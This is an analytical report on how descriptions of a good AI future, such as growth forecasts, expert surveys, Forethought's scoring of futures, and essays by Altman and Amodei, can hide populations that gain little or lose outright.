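# Who loses in a good AI outcome: how descriptions of success hide differences between groups, regions and generations

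## What is a hidden distributional divergence?

A distributional divergence occurs when someone judges an outcome good overall although at least one population fares badly in it. The divergence is hidden if the description of the outcome does not disclose it. This problem arises in macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices now would make the long-term future go better, and in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Writers in both fields often call a future with advanced AI good "for humanity" without saying how different parts of humanity fare. In alignment, the difficulty starts with the definition, because people intend different things. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, wants people to ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and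 at what cost, and one can ask much the same about a whole future.

A small, real example is a table of nine estimates of what AI could add to GDP, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. One row, drawn from work at the International Monetary Fund, gives a long-run gain of 4.7 to 19.5 per cent for the United States. The model behind that row, described in Alonso, Berg and colleagues' working paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), has a rich region and a poor one. AI enters the model as a new type of capital, "robots", that does the work of people. In one variant, robots easily replace unskilled workers, and the poor region lives by selling goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. When robots become twice as productive, the relative price of those goods drops and investors have less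 reason to put money into making them. The poor region can then end up permanently poorer than it started, "not just in relative but in absolute GDP".

The council adds that the top of the American range comes from the case in which AI replaces unskilled workers. The poor region's possible loss rests on the same assumption, but the row shows only the American number. That is reasonable in a report about American growth with "divergence" in its title, but it would be misleading to quote the table's 19.5 per cent as what AI could do for the world.

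### A world of ten people

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out over some period, including what happens along the way. A *population* is any group whose welfare can be followed through an outcome, such as an income group, a region, a generation or a kind of being. A *welfare profile* lists how each population fares, without combining the results. The *baseline* is the point of comparison for the outcome, such as today or a future without advanced AI. *Aggregation* turns the profile into one overall judgement. A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

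Now take a world of ten people in three groups, with two ways in which AI might turn out.

| Group | People | Income without AI | Outcome X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 2 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| Middle group | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Poor region | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Mean of all ten | | 21.5 | 95.9 | 44.5 |

The three group rows are the welfare profiles, with each person's income standing in for welfare, and the last row is one way of aggregating them. Income is an imperfect stand-in because, as Imas points out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, redistribution driven by AI could greatly harm welfare while the economy keeps growing.

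Mean income in X is more than twice that in Y, yet three out of ten people in X lose 40 per cent of an income that was already the lowest. Their loss barely changes the mean because poor people have little to lose in absolute terms. Total income in X rises by 744: the leading pair gains 700, the middle five gain 50, and the poor three lose 6. If the poor region had kept its 5 a head, the mean would have been 96.5 instead of 95.9.

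Y is a Pareto improvement on the baseline and X is not. The Pareto test cannot rank X against Y, because the leading pair does better in X and the other eight do better in Y. De Jasay, in *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, calls such changes, which have both gainers and losers, "objectively non-comparable". Ranking them requires a further rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* contrasts adding up everyone's welfare with maximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off. If income measures welfare, adding up puts X first. Maximin puts Y first and X last, below having no AI at all. Rules that give the worse-off extra weight, but not absolute priority, can put either X or Y first, depending on how much weight they add.

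### Worse off than what?

Whether a group has lost depends on the baseline. The middle group in X earns 50 per cent more than it would without AI, but 25 per cent less than it would in Y. The poor region does worse in X on both comparisons, but not necessarily compared with today. Suppose its people earn 3 today and would have reached 5 without AI. If they earn 3 in X, their income is the same as today but 40 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. The choice of baseline matters for real forecasts because poor countries can grow without AI. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which many developing nations grew faster than the richest ones. If we compared X only with today, we would attribute growth to AI that might have happened anyway.

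*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, uses another baseline. It models what happens if AI speeds up growth in rich economies and reaches production in poorer ones ten years later. In its central scenario, average income in the developing world after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. The same model suggests that everyone eventually benefits enormously from the takeoff. These results are consistent because poor countries gain compared with a world without AI but fall far short of a world in which AI reaches everyone at once. The second baseline is demanding, since the post gives four reasons to expect a lag, but it suits the post's purpose of estimating what a shorter lag would be worth.

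An absolute loss leaves a population worse off than in the baseline, as X leaves the poor region. This differs from a smaller gain, which leaves a population better off, but behind other groups or behind what it could have had. Much of the current forecasting about countries points to smaller gains. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head, depending on the country. Over ten years, that compounds to about 1 per cent at the bottom of the range and nearly 10 per cent at the top, so the gap between countries widens a lot even though AI makes no country in the range poorer.

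Judging whether a population that gains only a little has fared badly takes a standard as well as a baseline. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a strict standard, under which everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology and a mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. One of their cases is the obstetric forceps, which a London family of barber-surgeons developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than a century. Other doctors' patients were no worse off than before, but they kept dying in births that the forceps might have made survivable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast this with the three-point seat belt of 1959, which Volvo put under an open patent so that any manufacturer could use it without paying royalties. By their standard, an AI future that left the poor region at exactly 5 while everyone else grew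 rich would fall short, even though it would be a Pareto improvement.

### Four ways to lose sight of a loss

A writer can conceal a divergence without meaning to, and there are at least four ways of doing it.

Averaging is the simplest way to hide a divergence. The council's table includes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise world GDP by 7 per cent in ten years. In the ten-person world, that is 15 more units of income. The world figure would be the same if the leading pair took all 15, or if they took 16 and the poor region lost one. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) use a model to predict that AI will widen income gaps between countries and disproportionately benefit advanced economies.

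A forecaster may also leave a population out of the count. If the three poor people are dropped from the table, the mean of the remaining seven rises from 28.6 to 135.7 in X. Every group still counted gains, so X becomes a Pareto improvement. The economics of AI has a persistent gap of this kind. Alonso and colleagues complained in 2020 that research and policy debate dealt almost exclusively with advanced economies. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, still found existing research focused mainly on the United States and other large advanced economies. Filippucci and colleagues widened the field to all members of the OECD and the G20, two clubs of mostly rich or large economies. Their model contains 76 economies, but they describe the results outside the two clubs as "more rudimentary" and included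 mainly to close the model. The forecasts are therefore thinnest for many of the countries where an absolute loss is a real possibility.

Some descriptions give only the end state. In the simplest version of Alonso and colleagues' model, with one sector and one kind of worker, both regions are richer in the long run. But if robots replace workers very easily, investors first move money from the poor region to the rich one, where robots earn higher returns. The poor region's GDP falls for a time. Wages fall in both regions, but they fall further and take longer to recover in the poor one. "Both regions gain in the long run" is true of this outcome, but it omits the losses of workers whose best earning years coincide with the dip.

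The remaining way is to report one good and omit another. *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?* (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019) found that talk of AI's huge benefits tends to be superficial and often rests on speculative gains in a single area, such as medical care. It lists as wide open the question of whether AI will concentrate economic and political power, and in whose hands. In Outcome Y, everyone's income at least doubles. Suppose the leading country also gains control of the systems on which the other eight people depend, and those eight lose any say in how the systems run. The numbers in the table would stay the same. Coefficient Giving raises a similar worry about the most explosive growth scenario, in which whoever is ahead when the takeoff ends may get to write the rules for what follows.

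Reporting more goods is an obvious but incomplete remedy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do some of this in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where they trace wages, unemployment and labour's share of income alongside GDP. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article shows how a longer list of indicators can still hide who loses. Two people, Ann and Bob, each have two goods, say income and political influence. In one world, Ann has 1 of each and Bob has 2 of each. In the other, Ann has 1 of income and 2 of influence, and Bob has the reverse. Separate tables for each good, without names, would be identical in both worlds, because every table would list one person with 1 and one person with 2. Only a profile that follows each person across both goods shows that Ann comes last in everything in the first world.

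### Hidden, or stated and defended

As a rough test, a divergence is hidden if a reader can't tell from the description alone which populations end up below the baseline, whether or not the author knew about it. Many authors disclose the divergence openly, which lets them go on to defend it. Coefficient Giving, for example, centres its argument on the gap between rich and poor countries and publishes a calculator in which doubters can change the assumptions. The free trade debate has a long history of hidden divergences. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, accept that economists from Ricardo to Samuelson acknowledged the losers from free trade, but complain that standard textbooks and policy rhetoric obscure them with confident claims of net benefit.

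A divergence does not by itself show that the overall judgement is wrong. X fails the Pareto test, but so does going back from X to a world without AI, which would hurt seven people and help three. Almost every large change in history has harmed someone, so a rule against any change that causes a loss would have blocked most of them. Someone may also argue that a gain of 750 outweighs a loss of 6, or that a small transfer would undo the loss. If each of the leading pair gave up 3 of their 400, the poor region would be back at 5. Whether anyone would make that transfer is a separate question, and the mean cannot help answer it because it is 95.9 either way.

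## How do writers on the long-term future reduce an outcome to one score?

Many writers on the long-term future reduce an outcome to one number, though few would use mean income. One of the most careful attempts is *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher MacAskill (2025) from the research organisation Forethought. It divides the value of the future into two parts. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the value of its future, for example through extinction. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve.

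MacAskill argues that there is much more to gain from flourishing than from survival, using illustrative figures close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future is on average 10 per cent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would raise its probability by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. If survival is 99 per cent likely and surviving futures are on average only 1 per cent as good as they could be, the ratio rises to 9,801. MacAskill still puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark", because making good futures better is probably harder.

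Both quantities describe humanity as a whole. To see what happens to a region or an income group in this calculation, we have to look at how a future gets its percentage.

### From a gamble to a number

The measure comes from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in the same series. Extinction scores 0 and a "best feasible" future scores 1. The essay scores any other future by comparing it with a gamble between those two. If someone judges a future to be exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, that future scores 0.3.

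Moorhouse and MacAskill apply an old method from decision theory to the goodness of whole futures instead of one person's preferences. It works for any moral view that meets four conditions. The view must compare any two prospects, and its rankings must not run in circles. It must not treat any outcome as so good or so bad that no probability can offset it. And if it ranks one prospect above another, mixing both with the same third prospect must not reverse the order.

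Scoring futures through gambles does not require adding up everyone's welfare. In the ten-person world of the previous section, adding up incomes favours Outcome X, and giving the worst-off absolute priority favours Outcome Y. Supporters of either rule could express their views through gambles and arrive at scores. But they weigh one group against another before the first gamble, when they judge which future is "better". A future in which everyone is moderately well off can score 0.3, and so can one in which most people live superbly and one region is destitute, so nobody can tell from the score how welfare is distributed.

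The scale runs from extinction, at zero, to the best feasible future. Today's world is just another point on it, so the score doesn't count it as a loss when a population ends up worse off than it is now. Moorhouse and MacAskill count the end of humanity as extinction only if no morally valuable successor takes its place. A future in which humans die out and morally valuable machines succeed them could therefore score well above zero.

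The method assumes that any two prospects can be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption" and add that some reasonable views do not satisfy it. De Jasay's view would not, because it treats changes with both gainers and losers as non-comparable. On such a view, X and Y cannot be ranked, so they cannot be scored either.

Two thresholds then turn the score into a label. A future with at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible one is a "eutopia", or near-best future, and one with at least 50 per cent is "mostly great". The 50 per cent line is convenient for talking about probabilities, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say it has no special significance, and that going from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as going from 45 to 55. A mostly-great future can still lack up to half of the achievable value, and the label is the same whether everyone misses out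 on a little or one population misses out on everything.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that mostly-great futures are rare, and they use a toy model to show why. The model treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. One low factor is enough to make the product low. In their six-factor example, five factors lie between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth is 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.021.

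Moorhouse and MacAskill define the top of the scale with a small inconsistency. Their formal definition puts a best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, but their toy model puts it at the 99.9th, where the value is about 0.48. At the 99.99th it would be about 0.64. Most futures fall far short of both values, so the main argument still holds. However, the choice of percentile affects whether the moral view in the model counts as "fussy", their term for a view that makes mostly-great futures very unlikely. They suggest 1 per cent as a rough cut-off. A random future in the model has about a 1.6 per cent chance of being mostly great if the best feasible future is worth 0.48, and about a 0.6 per cent chance if it is worth 0.64, so the view is fussy at the 99.99th percentile but not at the 99.9th.

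The choice of factors matters more to the question of who loses. The examples given are happiness, autonomy and diversity, which are features of a whole future, so a happiness factor of 0.9 has already merged the happiness of everyone in it. Multiplying the incomes of the ten people instead would reflect the poor region's position: Y would come out about 33 times as high as X, because very low incomes sharply reduce the product. But a product of society-wide features can stay high when a group is neglected, even though it falls sharply when one of the features is.

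Moorhouse and MacAskill do consider distribution in the essay. They describe today's world as a moral catastrophe partly because of poverty and inequality. Their list of ways in which a rich future could go wrong includes one where some people live short, natural lives alongside others with extraordinarily long, enhanced ones, and another where very few people end up with the resources of space. But the unequal future is a catastrophe only "if inequality is intrinsically bad", and they deliberately avoid settling questions of that kind. Whether a loss lowers the score, and by how much, therefore depends on the moral view of the person judging it.

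### A wonderful future with a low score

A high score can hide a group that fares badly, but a future can also score low when no group does. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. By stipulation, no population in this future fares badly.

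A common-sense utopia confined to our solar system might still score close to zero. On views where value grows with scale, a galaxy full of flourishing could be billions of times as valuable. On other views, the utopia would lose value because it has too many people, too few, or the wrong kind of wellbeing. Its inhabitants might never notice a problem, since a larger society would not necessarily make any of them better off.

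Moorhouse and MacAskill write that if few futures come near the best, a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better to hope for than many futures that seem truly wonderful, even if those were certain. A eutopia scores at least 0.9, so a 60 per cent chance of one is worth at least 0.54, while any guaranteed future that isn't mostly great scores less than 0.5.

Suppose the common-sense utopia scores 0.1 only because it is small. The people alive when the gamble takes place could have had a wonderful life for certain. Instead they face a 40 per cent chance of dying in the extinction, and if the gamble succeeds, they get a much bigger civilisation that does nothing for them personally. Nearly all the gain goes to people who would otherwise never have existed. The gamble can be a good bet on an impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of people who may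 or may not come to exist, but it is a terrible one on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do to particular people. The 0.54 hides this disagreement about whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, it also hides a distributional divergence, because a whole generation would be worse off in expectation than under the guaranteed alternative.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not recommend taking the gamble. In a footnote they distinguish hoping for an outcome from choosing it, and mention that someone might think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. MacAskill also says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. Both points are safeguards, but the score includes neither. In his opening example, raising the average quality of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent is exactly as valuable as removing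 a one-in-five risk of a near-total loss of value. Someone who sets priorities from those figures alone has already accepted that large risks to other people can be traded for a better future.

Moorhouse has himself pointed to a potential "missing mood" in measuring futures as a fraction of the best feasible one. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the maximum value could be far better than today's world, he says, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real, even though the figure makes it sound barren. He is describing futures that are good for everyone but score low. The same caution applies to losses, because misery in one region of a vast future would be just as real, though it may lower the score by only a hundred-thousandth.

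### Goods that belong to a society

We could describe a good intermediate stage instead of scoring final outcomes. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the term "viatopia" for a stage at which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The idea is partly a reaction against utopian blueprints, which later generations have tended to find appalling.

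The essay borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls to describe what a viatopia needs. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. The essay extends the idea to "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever its people aim for. It suggests material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

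The analogy moves from goods that belong to a person, such as health, to goods that belong to a society, such as material abundance. A society can have plenty of material abundance while some of its members have none. Outcome X has more than twice the material abundance of Y, although people in its poor region live on 3 a head. Low catastrophic risk is less troubling in this respect, since a catastrophe that kills everyone spares no group. Gains from trade are more troubling, because a poor region can lose when the price of what it sells collapses, even as world output grows, as the models of Alonso and colleagues illustrate.

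Forethought calls the list provisional, meant to illustrate viatopia rather than define it. The essay also gives conditions for steering society well, such as keeping many futures possible and designing decisions so that people can realise what they value as fully as possible. A society that gave one region no say in anything would presumably fail the second condition, but "people" could also mean most people, and the essay doesn't specify which.

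Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last main essay of the *Better Futures* series, discusses concentration of power much more fully. It proposes ways to stop democracies from turning into autocracies once AI has weakened ordinary people's bargaining power, such as giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers. It also suggests that several countries develop advanced AI together, or that the United States credibly promise to share the benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty.

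Those proposals could protect many people who might otherwise lose. But the argument for sharing is largely strategic, because countries that can count on a share have less reason to race. The countries with the best prospects under such a deal are those that could otherwise race or withhold something. China is one, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have leverage through their place in the chip supply chain. A poor country with no chips and no AI industry has little to bargain with, so it would depend on other countries' generosity.

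*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) treats distribution separately. It sorts the aims of policy for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities, under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency concerns how much there is to share. An outcome is inefficient if a Pareto improvement is possible, meaning a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. If Y is the only alternative, outcome X is efficient, because moving to Y would make the leading pair worse off. Any fault in X therefore has to go under allocation.

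Keeping the headings apart also helps when one policy affects several of them. Under efficiency, Bostrom and colleagues discuss the danger that countries will fail to coordinate and so cause a catastrophe. One possible response is to prefer a path that gives a single actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. This could look like a clear improvement on a scale that measures only total benefit. If allocation is a separate heading, evaluators also have to ask what everyone else would be left with.

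They also avoid combining the headings into one score. In their "vector field" approach, they consider which way a policy should move, from wherever someone starts, once superintelligence is in prospect. For example, however much someone emphasizes economic equality today, the special circumstances of advanced AI may be a reason to emphasize it more, or to care about different kinds of inequality. An egalitarian and a libertarian could accept the same direction of change while still disagreeing about the ideal policy.

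Bostrom and colleagues want a strong proposal to do well under every heading, which gives little guidance when the headings conflict. They also aim to be neutral between widely held moral views and the private interests of "influential actors", so populations without influence count only if someone else's moral views include them.

### Asking researchers about "humanity"

Surveys of experts instead leave each respondent to combine the different effects of AI into one judgement. The practice goes back at least to a survey from 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), in which experts considered whether advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The best-known successor is the survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six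 leading AI venues the year before. It got 2,778 responses, or 15 per cent of the working addresses.

The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. They then judged its overall effect "on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100 per cent of probability between five kinds of impact. The best kind had rapid growth in human flourishing as its example, and the worst had human extinction. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results from 2,704 answers:

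| Impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

Four respondents who are all certain that Outcome X will happen could give four different answers. One could put all their probability on "extremely good" because mean income more than quadruples. Another could choose "on balance good" because seven people gain and three lose. A third, who gives priority to the poor, could reasonably choose "on balance bad", and a fourth, who thinks the gains and losses cancel out, might choose "more or less neutral". The neutral category is especially hard to interpret, because its 21 per cent can include both futures in which little changes and futures in which enormous gains offset enormous losses.

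The respondent might also put 70 per cent on good and 30 per cent on bad to represent the seven winners and the three losers. Because the percentages stand for probabilities, readers would take this to mean a 30 per cent chance that AI is bad for humanity, when the respondent meant that it will certainly be bad for three people in ten.

Summaries can simplify survey answers further. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the two bad categories from the previous year's survey add up to 31 per cent, which the post describes as the researchers' credence in AI making the world "markedly worse". The figure combines many private judgements about how to weigh people against each other, but the post presents it as a forecast about the world.

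The same researchers do worry about distribution when asked about it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 71 per cent saw AI worsening inequality, by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals, as a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years. On the overall question, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts put the inequality question to a random part of the sample, so at least about 39 per cent of respondents presumably hold both views. The views are compatible, because the two questions cover different periods and "concern" might mean either that something is likely or that it would be terrible. But the answers to the overall question alone don't show that so many of the optimists expect, or at least fear, an unequal future.

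A question about particular populations might get different answers, because wording has large effects in this field. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047 and of every *occupation* being automatable by 2116, although the two events seem nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

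The respondents are also an unusual group to judge what is good for humanity. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, women made up only about one in ten of the researchers it contacted, responded at two-thirds of the average rate, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. AI Impacts reasonably concludes that this barely changes the headline figures as estimates of what AI researchers think, but it matters more if we treat those figures as a judgment made for everyone else. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", so these answers predate the last three years of rapid progress.

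Newer surveys rely less on a single overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that still forecasts AI's overall impact on human society, now with 2040 as the date. A later round, reported in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered health, longevity, wealth and happiness separately. As the title suggests, the forecasts for these goods don't all move together, which a single overall question could not have shown. Separate forecasts are an improvement, but life expectancy is itself an average, and it could rise by ten years worldwide without rising at all in some countries.

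### Can anyone set priorities without a score?

The organisation AlgorithmWatch rejects much of this way of thinking. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that the calculations are falsely precise, because the probabilities about advanced AI come from polling experts about events without precedent, yet people put them into formulas designed for something more like coin flips. They also argue that the calculations only appear neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so focusing on it looks impartial, but the calculations favour whatever is easy to quantify and give less weight to dignity and justice, which are harder to quantify. On the rights-based view that Müller and Spielkamp prefer, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

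The charge of false precision has some force against *Better Futures*. Depending on which guesses we start from, improving the futures in which we survive is 36 or 9,801 times as large a problem as ensuring survival. MacAskill concludes that better estimates would be very valuable, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the formula adds little to the guesses. AI Impacts, which calls its own forecasts rough estimates, gives a sensible reply to the broader complaint. It says that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever decides. This reply defends asking experts for probabilities, but it doesn't address the problem with the word "humanity" in the question.

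The charge of neutrality is harder to assess. MacAskill says his argument doesn't require believing that only consequences matter, and the gambles can represent views that give great weight to equality. He also doubts that anyone can do without some notion of overall good. He suggests that even a strict believer in rights will want to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. Müller and Spielkamp would surely agree, but their objection concerns cases where a large number on one side cancels a wrong on the other. A score can't show that a harm shouldn't be traded against benefits at all.

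They also complain that long-termist work underrates slow institutional dangers, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against a catastrophe. This complaint is partly out of date or too sweeping, because much of *How to Make the Future Better* is about preventing autocracy.

Their alternative starts from rights, democratic participation and evidence of concrete harm, and uses tools such as impact assessments for fundamental rights. Forethought's *Viatopia* argues against taking urgent problems one at a time, because the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and we need a way to choose between them. For example, solving problems piecemeal doesn't tell us whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security, and it might lead us to grab short-term wins.

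This reply is right that somebody has to rank the options. Rights can rule out some of them, but people who might have lived could die whether AI is sped up or slowed down, and AlgorithmWatch's own impact assessments include methods for comparing risks. But the reply doesn't show that the ranking has to replace the welfare profile. A government could decide to speed up AI, say which patients it expects to save and which workers or regions it expects to harm, and defend the decision to all of them.

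## What do public visions of AI success say about who gains and who loses?

The most widely read descriptions of a good future with AI probably come from the people who build it. In September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*. A month later, Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, published a much longer one, *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) calls the pair the most sustained public account of what each firm thinks advanced AI would mean for civilisation. Neither essay rates the outcomes it describes, so readers have to work out from the text who gains and who loses. The table compares the two essays on the same five questions.

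| Question | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | "Everyone" | Sick people, poor countries, citizens of democracies, people living under repressive governments |
| Who loses or falls behind? | Workers in unspecified jobs; everyone but the rich, if computing power stays scarce | Poor countries at first, countries that have not industrialised, people who refuse the technology, rivals of a democratic coalition, and eventually perhaps anyone who lives by working |
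| By what measure? | Prosperity, and what people are able to do | Health, lifespan, income, political freedom, meaning |
| Against what baseline? | Today, and earlier generations | Mostly today's rich and poor countries |
| By when? | A couple of decades for feats that would once have looked like magic; a century for "unimaginable" prosperity | Five to ten years after powerful AI arrives |

The right-hand column is fuller partly because Amodei's essay is about ten times as long, though naming a group takes only a few words.

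### Better than anyone's life is now

Altman makes a very strong claim about distribution when he writes that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". If the best-off people in the ten-person world have an income of 50 today, everyone would need more than 50. Outcome Y at least doubles every income, but it would not meet that standard because the middle group gets only 40 and the poor region 15.

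Altman says "can", and his main condition is that the world builds enough infrastructure. In passages quoted in Siegler's *An AI Call to Arms*, Altman warns that without enough chips and energy, AI will be a scarce resource that causes wars and is "mostly a tool for rich people". Siegler, who shares much of Altman's optimism, reads this as a self-serving appeal for governments to help build this infrastructure. The appeal could still be right, since cheaper computing would help a clinic in a poor country that wants to use AI. But it would not protect a region whose exports lose value because of AI elsewhere. In Alonso and colleagues' model of a rich and a poor region, more productive robots cause the loss.

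Altman expects significant changes to jobs, "good and bad", but does not fear that people will run out of things to do. He says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He is comparing a lamplighter with people who live much later. Nearly everyone today could be richer than any lamplighter was, even if some lamplighters lost their work and died poorer for it.

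### Poor countries in Amodei's essay

Amodei deals with distribution much more directly. He contrasts income per head of about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa with about $75,000 in the United States. He writes that we should view it as "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. This standard, like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's, is stricter than the Pareto test.

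He is also less confident about spreading the gains than about inventing new technologies, because economic development runs into corruption, weak institutions and other human limits. He uses "powerful AI" to mean roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that five to ten years after such a system arrives, maybe half of the health benefits could have reached even the poorest countries. He suggests that a good goal would be for the developing world to be healthier by then than the developed world is today, even if rich countries are healthier still.

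He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years, and much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so sub-Saharan Africa would need the full decade to get near China's roughly $13,000, and longer after allowing for population growth. The claim about the rest of the developing world is weaker, because a country needs about $12,000 a head today to reach $75,000 in ten years. It would not hold for India, the world's most populous country, which has less than $3,000 a head at market exchange rates and would still be below $20,000.

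If American incomes grew by 10 per cent a year over the same decade, the average American would go from having about 37 times as much as the average African to about 16 times as much, but the gap in dollars would widen from $73,000 to roughly $182,000. Amodei openly doubts that people who start out poorer will catch up in the early years.

Other groups in the essay could do worse than that. Amodei mentions that automation poses challenges for countries that haven't yet industrialised, and leaves the solution to economists and policymakers. This is the closest he comes to describing the absolute loss in Alonso and colleagues' model. He also worries that the people least able to make good decisions will refuse the technologies that would help them, and end up as a "dystopian underclass". He thinks AI will probably become so cheap and capable in the long run that today's economic system no longer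 makes sense. He suggests several replacements, including a universal basic income, but says he has no clear answers.

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a lead in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips, and offer other countries the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting its strategy. People whose governments refused would go without, even if they had never chosen those governments. They are another group that would lose, and they are easy to miss because the proposal appears under "peace and governance" instead of under poverty. Amodei doesn't specify which benefits would depend on the deal. If they include medicines, the proposal conflicts with his hope of bringing better health to even the poorest countries, since some of those are autocracies. He doesn't present this exclusion as a loss. He defends the strategy by arguing that AI-powered authoritarianism is "too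 terrible to contemplate", not least for those who would live under it, which may be reason enough to accept the loss.

A reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* can tell fairly well who might be left behind, which is the test set at the start of this report. Shorter descriptions of the same vision are less informative. In his introduction, Amodei hopes for an outcome "where everyone is better off", and in his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he recalls the dream of raising "the quality of life for everyone". Someone who read only those lines would expect a Pareto improvement.

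### What the companies have written since

OpenAI's later statements vary widely in how much they promise. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company expects "more people" to live a fulfilling life than today. This is far weaker than Altman's claim about everyone, because population growth alone could make it true, and it could hold even if billions of people lost out. The company also concedes that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways", then turns to how good life can be in a world of widely distributed abundance. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects one person to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and thinks "many people" will figure out how to benefit.

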